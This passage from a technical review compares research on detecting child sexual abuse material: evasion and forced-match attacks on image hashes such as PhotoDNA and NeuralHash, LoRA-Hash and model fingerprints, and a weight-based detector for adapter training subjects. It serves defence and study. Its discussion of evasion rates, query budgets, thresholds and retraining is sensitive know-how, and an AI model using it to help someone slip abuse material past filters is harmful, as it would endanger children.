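Apple acknowledged the problems and told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all of their NeuralHash results and was looking for solutions. The false matches are therefore real, but false accusations wouldn't necessarily have been as common under Apple's plan. Apple's engineers had said that the system would flag an account only after around 30 matching images, and further checks could follow. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. A newer version that appeared on Macs in early 2024 gave very similar results.

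Microsoft's position is less clear. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe "constructive discussions" with the company, but it is they, not Microsoft, who state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. The trade publication CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the white-box attacks affect the deployed version. CyberInsider didn't specify which ones and said the details were withheld for safety reasons.

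Even this partial confirmation is important, because almost everything outsiders know about PhotoDNA comes from a leaked program. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Microsoft keeps updating PhotoDNA to reduce its errors, so until 2026 a defender could argue that the real system might behave differently from the leaked program.

Meta already warns in PDQ's published specification that the function isn't designed to withstand deliberate attacks, as Prokos and colleagues point out.

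### Why one study found the hashes robust

Madden and colleagues tested evasion and forced matches on 100 photographs and, contrary to other researchers, reported that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash showed "notable robustness". They argued that earlier researchers had given themselves unrealistic freedom to query the hash function, distort the picture and choose an easy threshold.

The table compares the main results. For Madden and colleagues, it gives the best rate any of their attacks achieved at the threshold they considered most relevant.

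| Study | Function | Access | Pictures or pairs | Evasion | Forced matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ | Black-box | 10,000 | 100% | Not tested |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | Black-box | 30 | Not tested | 100% |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Black-box | 30 | Examples only | 57% to 90% |
| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Black-box, limited queries | 100 | 92% | 0% |
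| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | Black-box, limited queries | 100 | 1% | 0% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | Black-box, limited queries | 100 | 28% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PhotoDNA, PDQ | Black-box | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash | White-box | 50 | 100% | 92% to 98% |
| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | White-box | Large set | Near 100% | Near 100% |

There is hardly any disagreement that PhotoDNA can be evaded. Madden and colleagues' best attack succeeded 92% of the time under their strict limits, which doesn't fit their headline conclusion. Their proposed defense, flipping some of the hash's bits at random, reduced the success rate to 27% at their preferred threshold. At a threshold where changing 20% of the bits was enough to escape, evasion still succeeded up to 99% of the time despite the defense.

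The choice of threshold explains much of the difference for NeuralHash. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion as successful only if more than 30% of the bits changed, which means at least 29 of NeuralHash's 96. Zhang and colleagues required only 18. Madden and colleagues also published their results for lower thresholds, and these look much less reassuring:

| Share of bits that must change to escape | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
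|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| More than 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| More than 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |

Even with limited queries, NeuralHash failed in 77% of cases at a threshold of 20%, which is close to the one Zhang and colleagues used. White-box access could explain the rest of the gap.

The two studies' results differ most for PDQ, where Jain and colleagues report an attack success rate of 73.4% and Madden and colleagues report 1%. Neither the threshold nor the image quality explains the gap, since Jain and colleagues' loosest threshold required slightly more bits to change and both studies limited visible change to 0.10. The biggest difference between the studies is the number of queries. Madden and colleagues stopped after about 5,000 per picture and, by their count, Jain and colleagues allowed up to 8 million.

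A limit of 5,000 queries makes much less sense for PDQ, which anyone can download and run privately, than for a system where the attacker has to send each attempt to somebody else's server, whose operator might notice. Madden and colleagues also mention that their slow software restricted how many pictures and queries they could process, so the limit partly reflects the constraints of their experiment. They showed that PDQ resists an attacker who gets only a few thousand tries.

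Madden and colleagues counted a forced match only if the two hashes agreed on more than 90% of their bits, and no attack achieved this. None of their attempts on these functions succeeded at the 30% threshold either, so the strict definition isn't the main reason they failed. Prokos and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of queries or more and accepted larger changes to the picture. On the scale where Madden and colleagues stopped at 0.10, those changes were about 0.19 for PhotoDNA and an easily visible 0.42 for PDQ.

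Another problem is that Madden and colleagues used different thresholds for the two attacks, while a platform has to choose one. They required evasion to change more than 30% of a hash's bits and a forced match to come within 10%, which favored the hash each time. If a platform counts hashes as matching when they differ in up to 30% of their bits, evasion is difficult, but a forced match only has to get within 30%. If it sets the limit at 10%, forced matches become difficult but evasion becomes easy.

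Their limit on visible change is also stricter than some attackers need. A person trading illegal pictures may accept visible noise as long as the content is clear. Someone planting a forced match on an innocent user has more reason to avoid visible changes, since the victim has to keep or forward the picture without becoming suspicious.

Madden and colleagues separately tested ordinary edits on 1,000 photographs, without attack software. All three functions held up well under compression at their main threshold, and under resizing. Other common edits changed more than 30% of the hash bits for a large share of the photographs, and one did so for almost every photograph with all three functions. Simple editing can therefore defeat a match by accident, which makes it hard to claim that the functions are robust in general.

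### How often people evade matching in practice

These success rates all measure how often an attack on the hash works when someone tries it. None of the papers measured how many people who upload abuse images try, and the share of images a platform catches depends heavily on that. Suppose that matching catches 90% of ordinary copies of listed images but no copies altered with attack software. The platform would still catch 88% of all uploaded copies if 2% were altered this way, but only 45% if half were.

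The real share is probably low, though the evidence is indirect. Platforms keep finding large numbers of matches, and NCMEC has reported a sharp rise in detections in recent years. Each correct match is an upload that someone either didn't try to disguise or disguised badly. But the count leaves out uploads that escaped detection, as does Civitai's count of blocked uploads. Police could estimate the share better by checking seized collections for altered copies of listed images.

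*Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* tests the hash in normal use and excludes deliberate attacks. It assumes that the hash will mostly monitor large amounts of ordinary data, where the main difficulty is avoiding false positives, and it still describes such hashes as an important tool against CSAM. Testing only normal use is a sensible way to judge a filter for careless uploaders, but it would be a poor way to judge a system meant to stop organized groups, whose members can share working attack software.

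When someone alters a harmless picture so that its hash matches a known abuse image's, a human moderator can open it, see a boat or a dog, and dismiss the report. Prokos and colleagues accept that this review makes the attack less effective on ordinary platforms, where the company can already see its users' files. In an encrypted messaging service, a false match could expose a private picture to a stranger, which is why most of these researchers object to scanning on users' own devices.

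Review has drawbacks on ordinary platforms too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's reported false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, and warn that people can lose access to their accounts and data while they wait for a decision. Prokos and colleagues note that companies often ban reported users even when the police conclude that the match was false. An attacker could also use up moderators' time by forcing matches in bulk. Review doesn't help against evasion, because moderators only check pictures that the system has flagged.

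In a response to academics who had criticized EU scanning proposals, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection compared CSAM detection to radar guns and airport scanners, which also make mistakes, and argued that procedures can keep those mistakes from harming innocent people. The comparison works well for false matches if the procedures are good. It works less well for evasion, because an attacker with a private copy of the hashing software can test thousands of altered images before uploading one, and drivers have no similar way to practice evading a radar gun.

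## Recognizing an altered copy of a known adapter

Perceptual hashes still catch many ordinary copies of a picture, even though attack software can defeat them. The closest equivalent for adapters is LoRA-Hash, a short code computed from the weights. This code should barely change when someone alters an adapter without ruining its function.

*LoRA-Hash*, by He, Chen and colleagues, presents a hash designed to catch plagiarism. On a site such as Civitai, a person can download someone else's adapter, change the weights slightly so that the SHA-256 hash no longer matches, and upload the result as their own work. The site's operators want to stop this but still let users remix each other's adapters, so they can't block everything that looks related. To define a copy for its tests, the paper compares pictures made with the original adapter and the altered one. The altered adapter counts as a copy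 if the pictures are nearly the same according to LPIPS, a standard measure of visual difference, and as either new work or broken if they clearly differ. The hash itself can be computed without generating pictures, which suits a hub that wants to avoid creating illegal ones.

### From weights to a code

He and colleagues first examined the weights of 500 adapters from Civitai. Most numbers in an adapter's table of changes, ΔW, are close to zero, and a few are very large. Deleting many of the small numbers hardly affected the generated pictures, while deleting a tiny fraction of the largest ones ruined them. LoRA-Hash therefore uses only the extreme values.

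The program first multiplies the adapter's two thin matrices to get ΔW for each layer. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, so two files can hold different numbers and do the same thing. When He and colleagues skipped this step, the hash did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55.

Next, the program subtracts each layer's average from its numbers and divides them by the layer's standard deviation. This makes the code insensitive to the overall strength of the adapter. It joins the layers into one long sequence, cuts the sequence into equal segments, and finds the largest and smallest number in each. Here is an invented example with four very short segments:

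| Segment | Numbers | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, −0.3, 4.2 | 4.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2, 2.9, −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −3.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.0, −0.2, 5.1 | 5.1 | −0.2 |

Each bit is 1 if the value goes down from one segment to the next and 0 otherwise. The largest values go down, down and up, which gives 110. The smallest go up, down and up, which gives 010. The whole code is 110010, and it stays the same if every number in the table shifts by less than 0.1.

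Two adapters match if their codes differ in no more than about 4% of their bits, or 5 bits in a 128-bit code. If the codes of unrelated adapters were random, two 128-bit codes would falsely match about once in 10³⁰ comparisons. He et al. warn that the real rate is higher, because adapters for the same base model share some structure.

### How many altered copies it caught

The test set contains 500 Civitai adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 11 altered versions of each, for 6,000 files in all. He and colleagues made the altered versions by adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, reducing the rank of the update, or rewriting the file in a mathematically equivalent form. The main test measured how well the hash distinguished altered copies from unrelated adapters. They also ran a stress test to find the method's limits under the hardest conditions.

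The table gives recall when the threshold allows 1% false positives. The other four methods are older hashes, mostly designed for full neural networks.

| Method | Main test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Hash | 100% | 51.1% |
| SIM-Hash | 91.2% | 39.2% |
| NTS-Hash | 89.8% | 50.6% |
| NET-Hash | 70.5% | 27.6% |
| HOS-Hash | 35.2% | 36.9% |

At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, LoRA-Hash still caught 99.4% of the copies in the main test and 50.6% in the stress test. He et al. argue that the main test is closer to normal use, where adapters that shouldn't match are usually unrelated and easy to tell apart. That is plausible for plagiarism on a large site, but less reassuring for a list of banned adapters, because the files a hub most needs to separate may be closely related, such as an adapter depicting a child and one depicting an adult, made by the same person with the same software.

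The scored group also seems to have been much smaller than 6,000. The exact recall in the main test is 99.43%, which matches 175 out of 176. No whole number out of the 5,500 altered copies rounds to that figure. If 176 copies were scored, LoRA-Hash beat NTS-Hash in the stress test by one copy, 90 to 89. He et al. say LoRA-Hash "significantly outperforms all baselines" in that test. Its AUROC is better, 0.92 against 0.87, but the two methods are practically tied at a threshold a hub might use.

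The false-positive rates are a bigger problem for a hub. They appear to apply to pairs of adapters, but a hub compares every upload with its whole list. At 0.1% per pair, an innocent upload would falsely match, on average, one entry in a list of 1,000 banned adapters. A hub would need a far stricter threshold, and the main results don't include LoRA-Hash's recall at such a threshold.

Hashing an adapter took only 118 milliseconds and 2.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 168 milliseconds for SHA-256. At that speed, one machine could hash a million adapters in about 33 hours. But all the adapters in the test were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which now accounts for a small part of the adapters people share. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a sample of more than 63,000 image adapters, of which only 4% were for that model and 69% were for FLUX. He et al. leave SDXL and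 other models to future work.

A method that works well on one kind of model can work poorly on another. *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents NET-Hash, which was designed for full image-recognition networks. It identified more than 98% of pirated copies of those networks, with about 3% false alarms. On adapters, it missed nearly a third of the copies in the easier test.

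### Fingerprints that identify a model's parent

A larger body of research covers methods for identifying which model another was derived from, usually to settle disputes about stolen language models. Most of these methods need a full model.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two language models. Some rearrangements of a model's weights change the stored numbers without changing what the model does, so the method first aligns the two models by matching the numbers that represent each word. It then compares parts of their attention layers, using a measure of similarity that ignores rotation and rescaling. The paper tests the method on 60 pairs in which one model was derived from the other and 90 pairs of unrelated models. Some of the derived models had gone through very large amounts of further training, and others were missing whole parts of the network. The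 method classified all 150 pairs correctly, taking under 30 seconds per pair on one graphics card. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5% similarity.

Simpler comparisons work less well on altered copies. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a direct comparison of weights showed almost no similarity between a model and a version that developers had made smaller by removing parts.

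Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, present a tool designed so that a hub could run it on every upload. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte language model, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with stored samples from known models. It named the right parent for all 13 models in the scored test and made no false match in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. Bin Adil and Aamir describe this as "no errors at this scale", but even if the comparisons were independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%.

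Both methods compare the full weights of language models, which an adapter file doesn't contain. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines LoRA fine-tuning, but it aims to identify which base model a fine-tuned language model came from, so it doesn't identify a banned adapter either.

These methods can be applied to banned checkpoints, which do contain all the weights, but they may not show which checkpoint a model came from. A hub needs to know that when somebody fine-tunes a banned checkpoint a little further and uploads the result, because thousands of harmless checkpoints may descend from the same base model. In Zeng and colleagues' results, two fine-tunes of Llama 2, Vicuna and the official chat version, are 99.95% and 99.93% similar to the base model. Scores like these show that a model belongs to the family, but not which member it came from. Bin Adil and Aamir left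 comparisons with a wrong parent from the same family out of their test, reasonably, because those models really are related, but a hub would need those comparisons.

Their method for merged models is more promising. Most merging software takes something close to a weighted average of the models' weights, so a sample of the merged model's weights is nearly the same weighted average of its parents' samples. Given a list of possible parents, the tool can estimate the proportions. For one model with a published recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still did not classify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were too alike. If this worked on image models, a hub could look for a banned checkpoint inside a merged one, which exact hashing can't do. The hub would need a sample of the banned checkpoint's weights as well as its hash.

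### When someone trains the adapter again

He and colleagues assume that the plagiarist doesn't retrain the adapter and has no access to the private pictures used to train it. This is sensible for plagiarism, since the plagiarist wants someone else's work for free. But a person who made a CSAM adapter already has the pictures and can retrain it, which LoRA-Hash's tests don't cover. Europol describes makers who keep improving and re-releasing their models.

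The best evidence on retraining comes from harmless adapters for image classification. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained adapters for seven versions of CLIP, a model that connects pictures with text, on eight tasks such as recognizing traffic signs or types of car. They trained three adapters for each combination of model and task, changing only the random choices made during training.

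The adapters were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two adapters' weight changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Two separately trained adapters | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Same base model, same task | 0.424 |
| Same base model, different task | 0.014 |
| Different base model, same task | 0.0002 |

Retraining on the same data produces an adapter that is clearly related to the old one but far from a copy. Kawamoto and colleagues explain the similarity with a simplified model of training. All runs on one base model start with the same gradient, so their weights tend to move in a common direction. Separately trained base models arrange their internal features differently, so adapters trained on them don't share that direction.

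Another experiment tested whether a particular adapter could be found inside a merge of two, four or seven adapters. The test perfectly distinguished merges containing the adapter from ordinary merges without it. It did much worse when the merge without the adapter contained a retrained twin, meaning an adapter trained separately on the same base model and data. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, the test found the right adapter only 52% of the time.

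In a plagiarism investigation, mistaking a second adapter trained on the same data for a copy of the first is a serious error, because its maker may have copied nothing. But a model hub would want to catch both, because if an adapter trained on abuse images is illegal, a second one trained on the same images is just as bad.

LoRA-Hash would probably miss the twin at its usual threshold, which allows only about 4% of the bits to differ. SIM-Hash, one of the older methods in the comparison, computes its bits differently but provides a rough estimate, because the share of its bits that differ depends directly on the cosine. At a cosine of 0.424, about 36% of the bits should differ, compared with 50% for unrelated weights. In principle, a longer code with a much looser threshold could distinguish 36% from 50%. Whether it would work on real image adapters is unknown, and the shared structure that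 He and colleagues warn about would make it harder.

The twins in this experiment were also as alike as separate training runs can reasonably be. An adapter trained with other settings or on a different selection of pictures might have a lower cosine similarity. One trained for a different base model would share almost nothing with the listed adapter, often not even the same layers, so a list would need a new entry for each base model even if the maker used the same pictures every time.

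### What carries over from image hashes

Adapter hashes and image hashes both need a match threshold, but researchers have to measure the trade-off between missed copies and false matches separately for each hash and each kind of file. The false-match rate of PDQ, an image hash, on WhatsApp-sized traffic can't help a hub choose how many differing bits to allow in a LoRA-Hash match.

Knowing how the detector works probably also helps an attacker in both cases. LoRA-Hash's method is public and has no secret key, so anyone can compute a hash on their own computer, as with PDQ. A hub could keep its settings private, but PhotoDNA's history suggests that it shouldn't rely on them staying private. An uploader can also learn from a blocked upload that the hub blocks that version, although the hub can limit attempts and watch for accounts that make many of them.

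Researchers have tested deliberate evasion most thoroughly on fingerprints for language models. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for ten schemes that had mostly been tested only against ordinary changes. The attacks worked every time against eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% of the time against the other two. For another scheme, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that an attacker who knows all its secrets can evade detection completely, but that nearly all copies stay detectable when the attacker knows only the general method. All these schemes identify a model by its answers to questions, so their failure rates don't apply to a hash of the weights, but they do show that a method that withstands ordinary changes can do much worse against deliberate attacks.

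*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* describes a detector that looks for what an adapter learned, not for copies of a known one. Its AUROC fell only from 0.992 to 0.971 under the heaviest random noise tested, but the researchers also found two other evasion techniques that were "moderately effective" and withheld the details. Tests with random noise are a poor measure of how well a detector would work against someone who knows what it looks for.

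He et al. tested attacks adapted to LoRA-Hash in an appendix, but their main results come from a fixed set of changes. The tests behind those results are more like testing image hashes against compression and resizing than like the attacks that defeated PhotoDNA.

The comparison with images is weakest on how much of the file an uploader can change. An altered picture has to look the same to a person. Nobody looks at an adapter's weights, so an uploader can change them by any amount as long as the adapter still works with its base model.

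This gives the uploader more freedom in one respect, because an altered CSAM adapter only has to produce the same kind of pictures as before, not the same pictures. He and colleagues count an altered adapter as a copy only if its pictures closely resemble the original's. Their definition is good for protecting remixes but bad for enforcing a ban, because it excludes adapters whose pictures have changed but which remain just as harmful.

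In another respect, adapters leave less room for alteration than pictures or full models do. Someone who rearranges a full checkpoint can adjust all its parts to fit one another, but an adapter has to fit a base model that downloaders already have and the adapter's maker doesn't control. The large values that LoRA-Hash relies on also seem to be the ones the adapter needs to work, whereas a picture can change in ways that affect its hash but don't matter to the viewer. A well-designed adapter hash might therefore be harder to evade than PhotoDNA, as long as nobody retrains the adapter, but the published results don't settle this.

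False matches also have different consequences. Liu and colleagues worry that someone could shape a harmful model so that its hash matches an approved one. With a list of banned adapters, someone might instead shape a harmless adapter to match a banned entry. LoRA-Hash's main results cover only copies altered to avoid a match. A moderator can dismiss a false image match at a glance, but checking an adapter could mean running it and generating illegal images, so each false match would burden a hub more than a photo site.

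Evasion rates for image hashes, such as the near-100% success rates of attacks on PhotoDNA or PDQ's 1% failure rate under limited queries, therefore can't be used to predict how often LoRA-Hash would fail. The image research is mainly useful for deciding what to test. Tests on weights have given good results for altered copies of adapters for one image model, and mixed results on harder comparisons. Only one experiment has covered retrained twins, and it was on image classifiers.

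A better estimate would come from an experiment with lawful adapters, such as ones depicting particular objects or consenting adults. One team would put several hundred of them on a hash list, covering SDXL and FLUX as well as Stable Diffusion 1.5. An independent team would try to get working versions past the list. In some trials they would know exactly how the hash works, and in others they would learn only whether each upload was blocked. The teams should report results for altered files and retrained adapters separately, because a hash may handle them very differently. People would judge whether each adapter still produced its subject, even if the pictures differed from the original's.

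The experiment would also need many thousands of harmless adapters, including close relatives of the listed ones, to find a threshold with few enough false matches for moderators to handle. The evasion rate a hub needs to know would be the share of altered adapters that still worked but went undetected at that threshold. The researchers could publish that rate without revealing the successful evasion methods.

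## Reading an adapter's training subject from its weights

LoRA-Hash and similar fingerprints detect copies of a listed adapter, so they can't help with an adapter that nobody has examined. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a detector that estimates from an adapter's weights what kind of pictures its maker trained it on. It doesn't need a hash list, generated images or any information from the uploader. The detector works very well on harmless subjects, including children's faces, but the researchers never tested it on an adapter that produces CSAM.

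### What descriptions leave out

The AISI researchers first checked how much a moderator could learn about an adapter without analyzing its weights. They collected the titles, tags and descriptions of 63,288 image adapters on one large platform, along with the training details that some software saves inside the weight file. Two programs, which they call only Software A and Software B, produced about two-thirds of the adapters.

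| Training software | Share of adapters | What the file records |
|---|---|---|
| Software A | 21% | Detailed settings, information about the training pictures, how often captions and trigger words appeared |
| Software B | 45% | Base model, length of training, one trigger word |
| Other | 34% | Varies |

Only about one adapter in five reliably comes with a detailed training record, and the uploader controls both that record and the description. Trigger words, which users type to call up what an adapter has learned, often don't make the subject clear either. On Civitai, a large portion of them aren't valid English words, and they vary in how well they match the sample pictures, according to *What Lurks Within?* (2025).

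The researchers also searched 13,224 detailed Software A records for signs of a hidden trigger. About 12% of these adapters used a rare trigger word, and 1.6% had extra training on ordinary pictures to preserve the model's normal behavior. Only 22 adapters had both. These may be harmless, because people use the same techniques to teach a model what their dog looks like. The count is also weak evidence of how common hidden triggers are, since someone hiding one has good reason not to record it.

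### Earlier attempts to classify adapters

Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, showed that an adapter's weights can reveal the artistic style it was trained on. They trained adapters on paintings by 140 artists and found that adapters for the same artist had similar weights, even though their training pictures overlapped by only 37% on average. But all their adapters had the same rank and training settings, while adapters on a hub vary widely in both.

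Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, did this on a much larger scale. They released 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on 4 to 15 pictures from one of 264 classes, such as a particular breed of dog. The classes belong to ten categories, including dogs, cars and fruit. Training took 2,096 hours of GPU time, or about 75 seconds per adapter.

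The researchers then trained classifiers to predict an adapter's general category from its weights, using sets of up to 50,000 adapters. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time. They left the full set of 100,000 for later work because it required too much computation.

| Adapters in the set | Accuracy with all 99,648 weights | Accuracy with compressed weights | Accuracy with a few summary statistics |
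|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 65.8% | 81.4% | 64.8% |
| 50,000 | 93.3% | 78.3% | 93.2% |

With all the weights, the classifier needed tens of thousands of labeled adapters to do well, and nobody has that many labeled CSAM adapters. But when tested one layer at a time, it reached 97% accuracy on the set of only 1,000 adapters using a single value layer in the model's cross-attention, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. The AISI researchers later used the same kind of layer.

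The last column of the table shows that, for the largest set, five statistics for a whole adapter, such as the average and the largest weight, predict its category as accurately as all 99,648 weights. This is strange because the same statistics calculated separately for each layer contain more information but reached only 64%. Duszenko and Bielak don't explain this. They trained every adapter with identical settings, so the overall size of the weights may have revealed the category, and that signal could disappear when people choose their own settings.

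They also tried to detect explicit content, using 80 adapters trained on sexually explicit anime and manga pictures and 80 trained on ordinary subjects. The best version was 98% accurate, but the test set held only 32 adapters, and the researchers picked the layer that performed best in evaluation. The ordinary pictures came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell drawings from photographs.

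### The strongest direction in each layer

The AISI method describes each layer's table of weight changes, ΔW, by a single direction. For example, if ΔW has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), it turns any input (x, y) into (3x, 4x), which always lies along the direction (3, 4). Dividing (3, 4) by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

Multiplying every weight by 4 makes the adapter four times as strong but leaves its direction unchanged. The rows become (12, 0) and (16, 0), and the output lies along (12, 16), which has length 20. Dividing by 20 gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

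Most matrices can push their output in several directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, separates these and ranks them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is an output direction, each v is the input direction that activates it, and each σ is a strength, with the largest first. In the example, σ₁ is 5, u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), v₁ is (1, 0), and there are no other terms. The AISI method keeps only u₁, the leading left singular vector.

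To teach an image model a subject, an adapter has to respond to a cue, such as a trigger word, and push the picture toward the subject. In a simplified model of this, v₁ represents the cue and u₁ represents the push. Changing the trigger word changes v₁, but u₁ should stay about the same if the adapter still produces the same subject, so the method uses u₁. In the main test, described below, classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.979 with u₁ and 0.822 with v₁. Using both was no better than using u₁ alone.

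Real adapters don't fit the simplified model exactly, so the researchers also used a known theorem to bound how far u₁ can turn when the weights change. Let g be the gap between the two largest strengths, σ₁ − σ₂, and let ε be the size of the change, measured as the greatest length it can produce from an input of length 1. If ε is smaller than g, the sine of the angle that u₁ turns through is at most ε/(g − ε). In the example g is 5, so a change of size 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, which is roughly 6 degrees. With a gap of 0.6, the same change gives a bound of 5, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. The method is therefore most reliable when one learned change is much stronger than the others in a layer.

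For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program computes u₁ for 16 cross-attention value layers and joins the resulting vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers. It also aligns the vectors' signs, because (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) describe the same line. A simple classifier then learns from labeled adapters how much each number should count toward each category. All of this runs on an ordinary processor. SDXL and FLUX have different layers, so each needs its own detector.

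In the AISI survey, about a fifth of the adapters whose layers were identifiable changed only feed-forward or projection layers, so a detector built for attention layers has no weights to examine in them. This looks fixable, because in a small test on 120 adapters, u₁ worked equally well when the researchers took it from the other layers. It is less clear whether a detector could screen an adapter that changes only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. The researchers did not test this, and half of the adapters with detailed Software A records had changed the text encoder.

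### Harmless adapters as stand-ins

A classifier needs labeled examples, but most researchers cannot train one directly on CSAM adapters. Because UK law has banned creating or possessing CSAM in all contexts, most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes similar restrictions in the United States and recommends research on proxies, or lawful properties that stand in for the illegal one.

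The choice of proxy determines what the results can show. The US legal definition of CSAM combines two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a two-part proxy, a child wearing glasses. The AISI researchers used only age, training adapters on faces of different apparent ages and testing whether they could identify the age group from u₁.

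The faces were computer-generated and came from a public dataset that Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) labeled by age in *AI-Face*. The label "child" means 0 to 14, "youth" means 15 to 24 and "adult" means 25 to 44. The legal cutoff at 18 falls within the youth group, so a 16-year-old gets the same label as a 23-year-old. A detector trained on these labels can't learn that cutoff, however accurately it predicts them.

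Software assigned most of the age labels. Lin and colleagues checked it on two sets of 1,000 pictures, chosen because another dataset labeled them differently. Human judges agreed with the software on 86% of one set and 77% of the other. These were probably hard cases, so the labels are likely to be more accurate overall. Labeling errors also matter less here because each adapter learns from a group of pictures.

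### Telling seven subjects apart

The main test used 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seven categories. The researchers varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random so that the classifier couldn't use these settings to tell the categories apart. They repeatedly trained it on four-fifths of the adapters and tested it on the rest. Each AUROC in the table measures how well the classifier separated one category's adapters from all the others.

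| Category | Adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Faces grouped by apparent age | 300 | 0.998 |
| Plant and animal genera | 300 | 0.984 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |
| Average | | 0.976 |

These scores overstate how close the task is to being solved. When the classifier had to choose a single category for each adapter, its accuracy averaged about 76% across categories. It mostly confused categories that look alike, such as birds and scenes, and was best at identifying faces.

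The signal seems to come from what the adapters learned. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to chance (0.50). Classifiers that tried to recover the training settings from u₁ also did about as well as chance. The detector needs few examples. It reached about 0.87 with three training adapters per category and about 0.97 with 80, so a hub could train its own.

A harder problem is that almost every category came from its own collection of pictures, so a classifier could learn to recognize the collection by its typical lighting or framing without learning much about the subject. *Evaluation without Generation* found that classifiers using raw weights can do this.

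Birds appeared in two collections, so the AISI researchers used them to check whether u₁ captures the subject or merely the source of the pictures. When they trained a bird detector on both collections, its AUROC was 0.957. When they trained it on one and tested it on the other, the AUROC fell to 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. Both scores are well above the 0.5 expected from chance, which supports their conclusion that u₁ does capture the subject. But the drop is large, and a hub would face it constantly, because nearly every uploader has a different collection. I'd expect the detector's AUROC on a real hub to be closer to 0.8 than to 0.976.

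### Apparent age as the test case

The age test compared adapters trained on pictures of children, youths and adults. The AUROC was 0.993 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.987 for SDXL and 0.978 for FLUX.1-schnell. All 300 Stable Diffusion adapters used faces from the same dataset, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing which dataset an adapter was trained on. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the classifier can judge age when adapters are trained on pictures from other datasets. There was no age test across two datasets like the one for birds.

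Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures from the web, and the best found 94% of the children. Those methods examine single pictures rather than adapters, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that age is also harder to judge in ordinary pictures than in a tidy dataset of cropped faces.

Most uploads to a hub have nothing to do with age, so a useful detector should not confidently assign them an age group. The researchers tested the age detector on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. An even split across the three age groups would give each a probability of 0.333. The most likely group's probability averaged 0.367, and no adapter reached 0.7, the level the researchers counted as confident. An SDXL version also made no confident errors on 627 adapters.

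Zero errors in 627 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, or 48 false flags per 10,000 uploads, even if uploads resemble the test adapters. The researchers also do not report recall for child adapters at the 0.7 cutoff.

Another test is harder to interpret. The detector also gave no confident answers for 100 adapters trained on people from outside the age dataset, and its top probability averaged 0.40. The researchers count this as a success because it shows that the detector doesn't react to every face. But people in pictures have apparent ages even without labels. If most of those adapters depicted adults, a working age detector should have classified them as adults. The low probabilities may mean that it can't recognize age in unfamiliar pictures, in which case it could also miss children. Testing it on labeled adapters from a second face dataset would settle this.

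### Mixed training and hidden triggers

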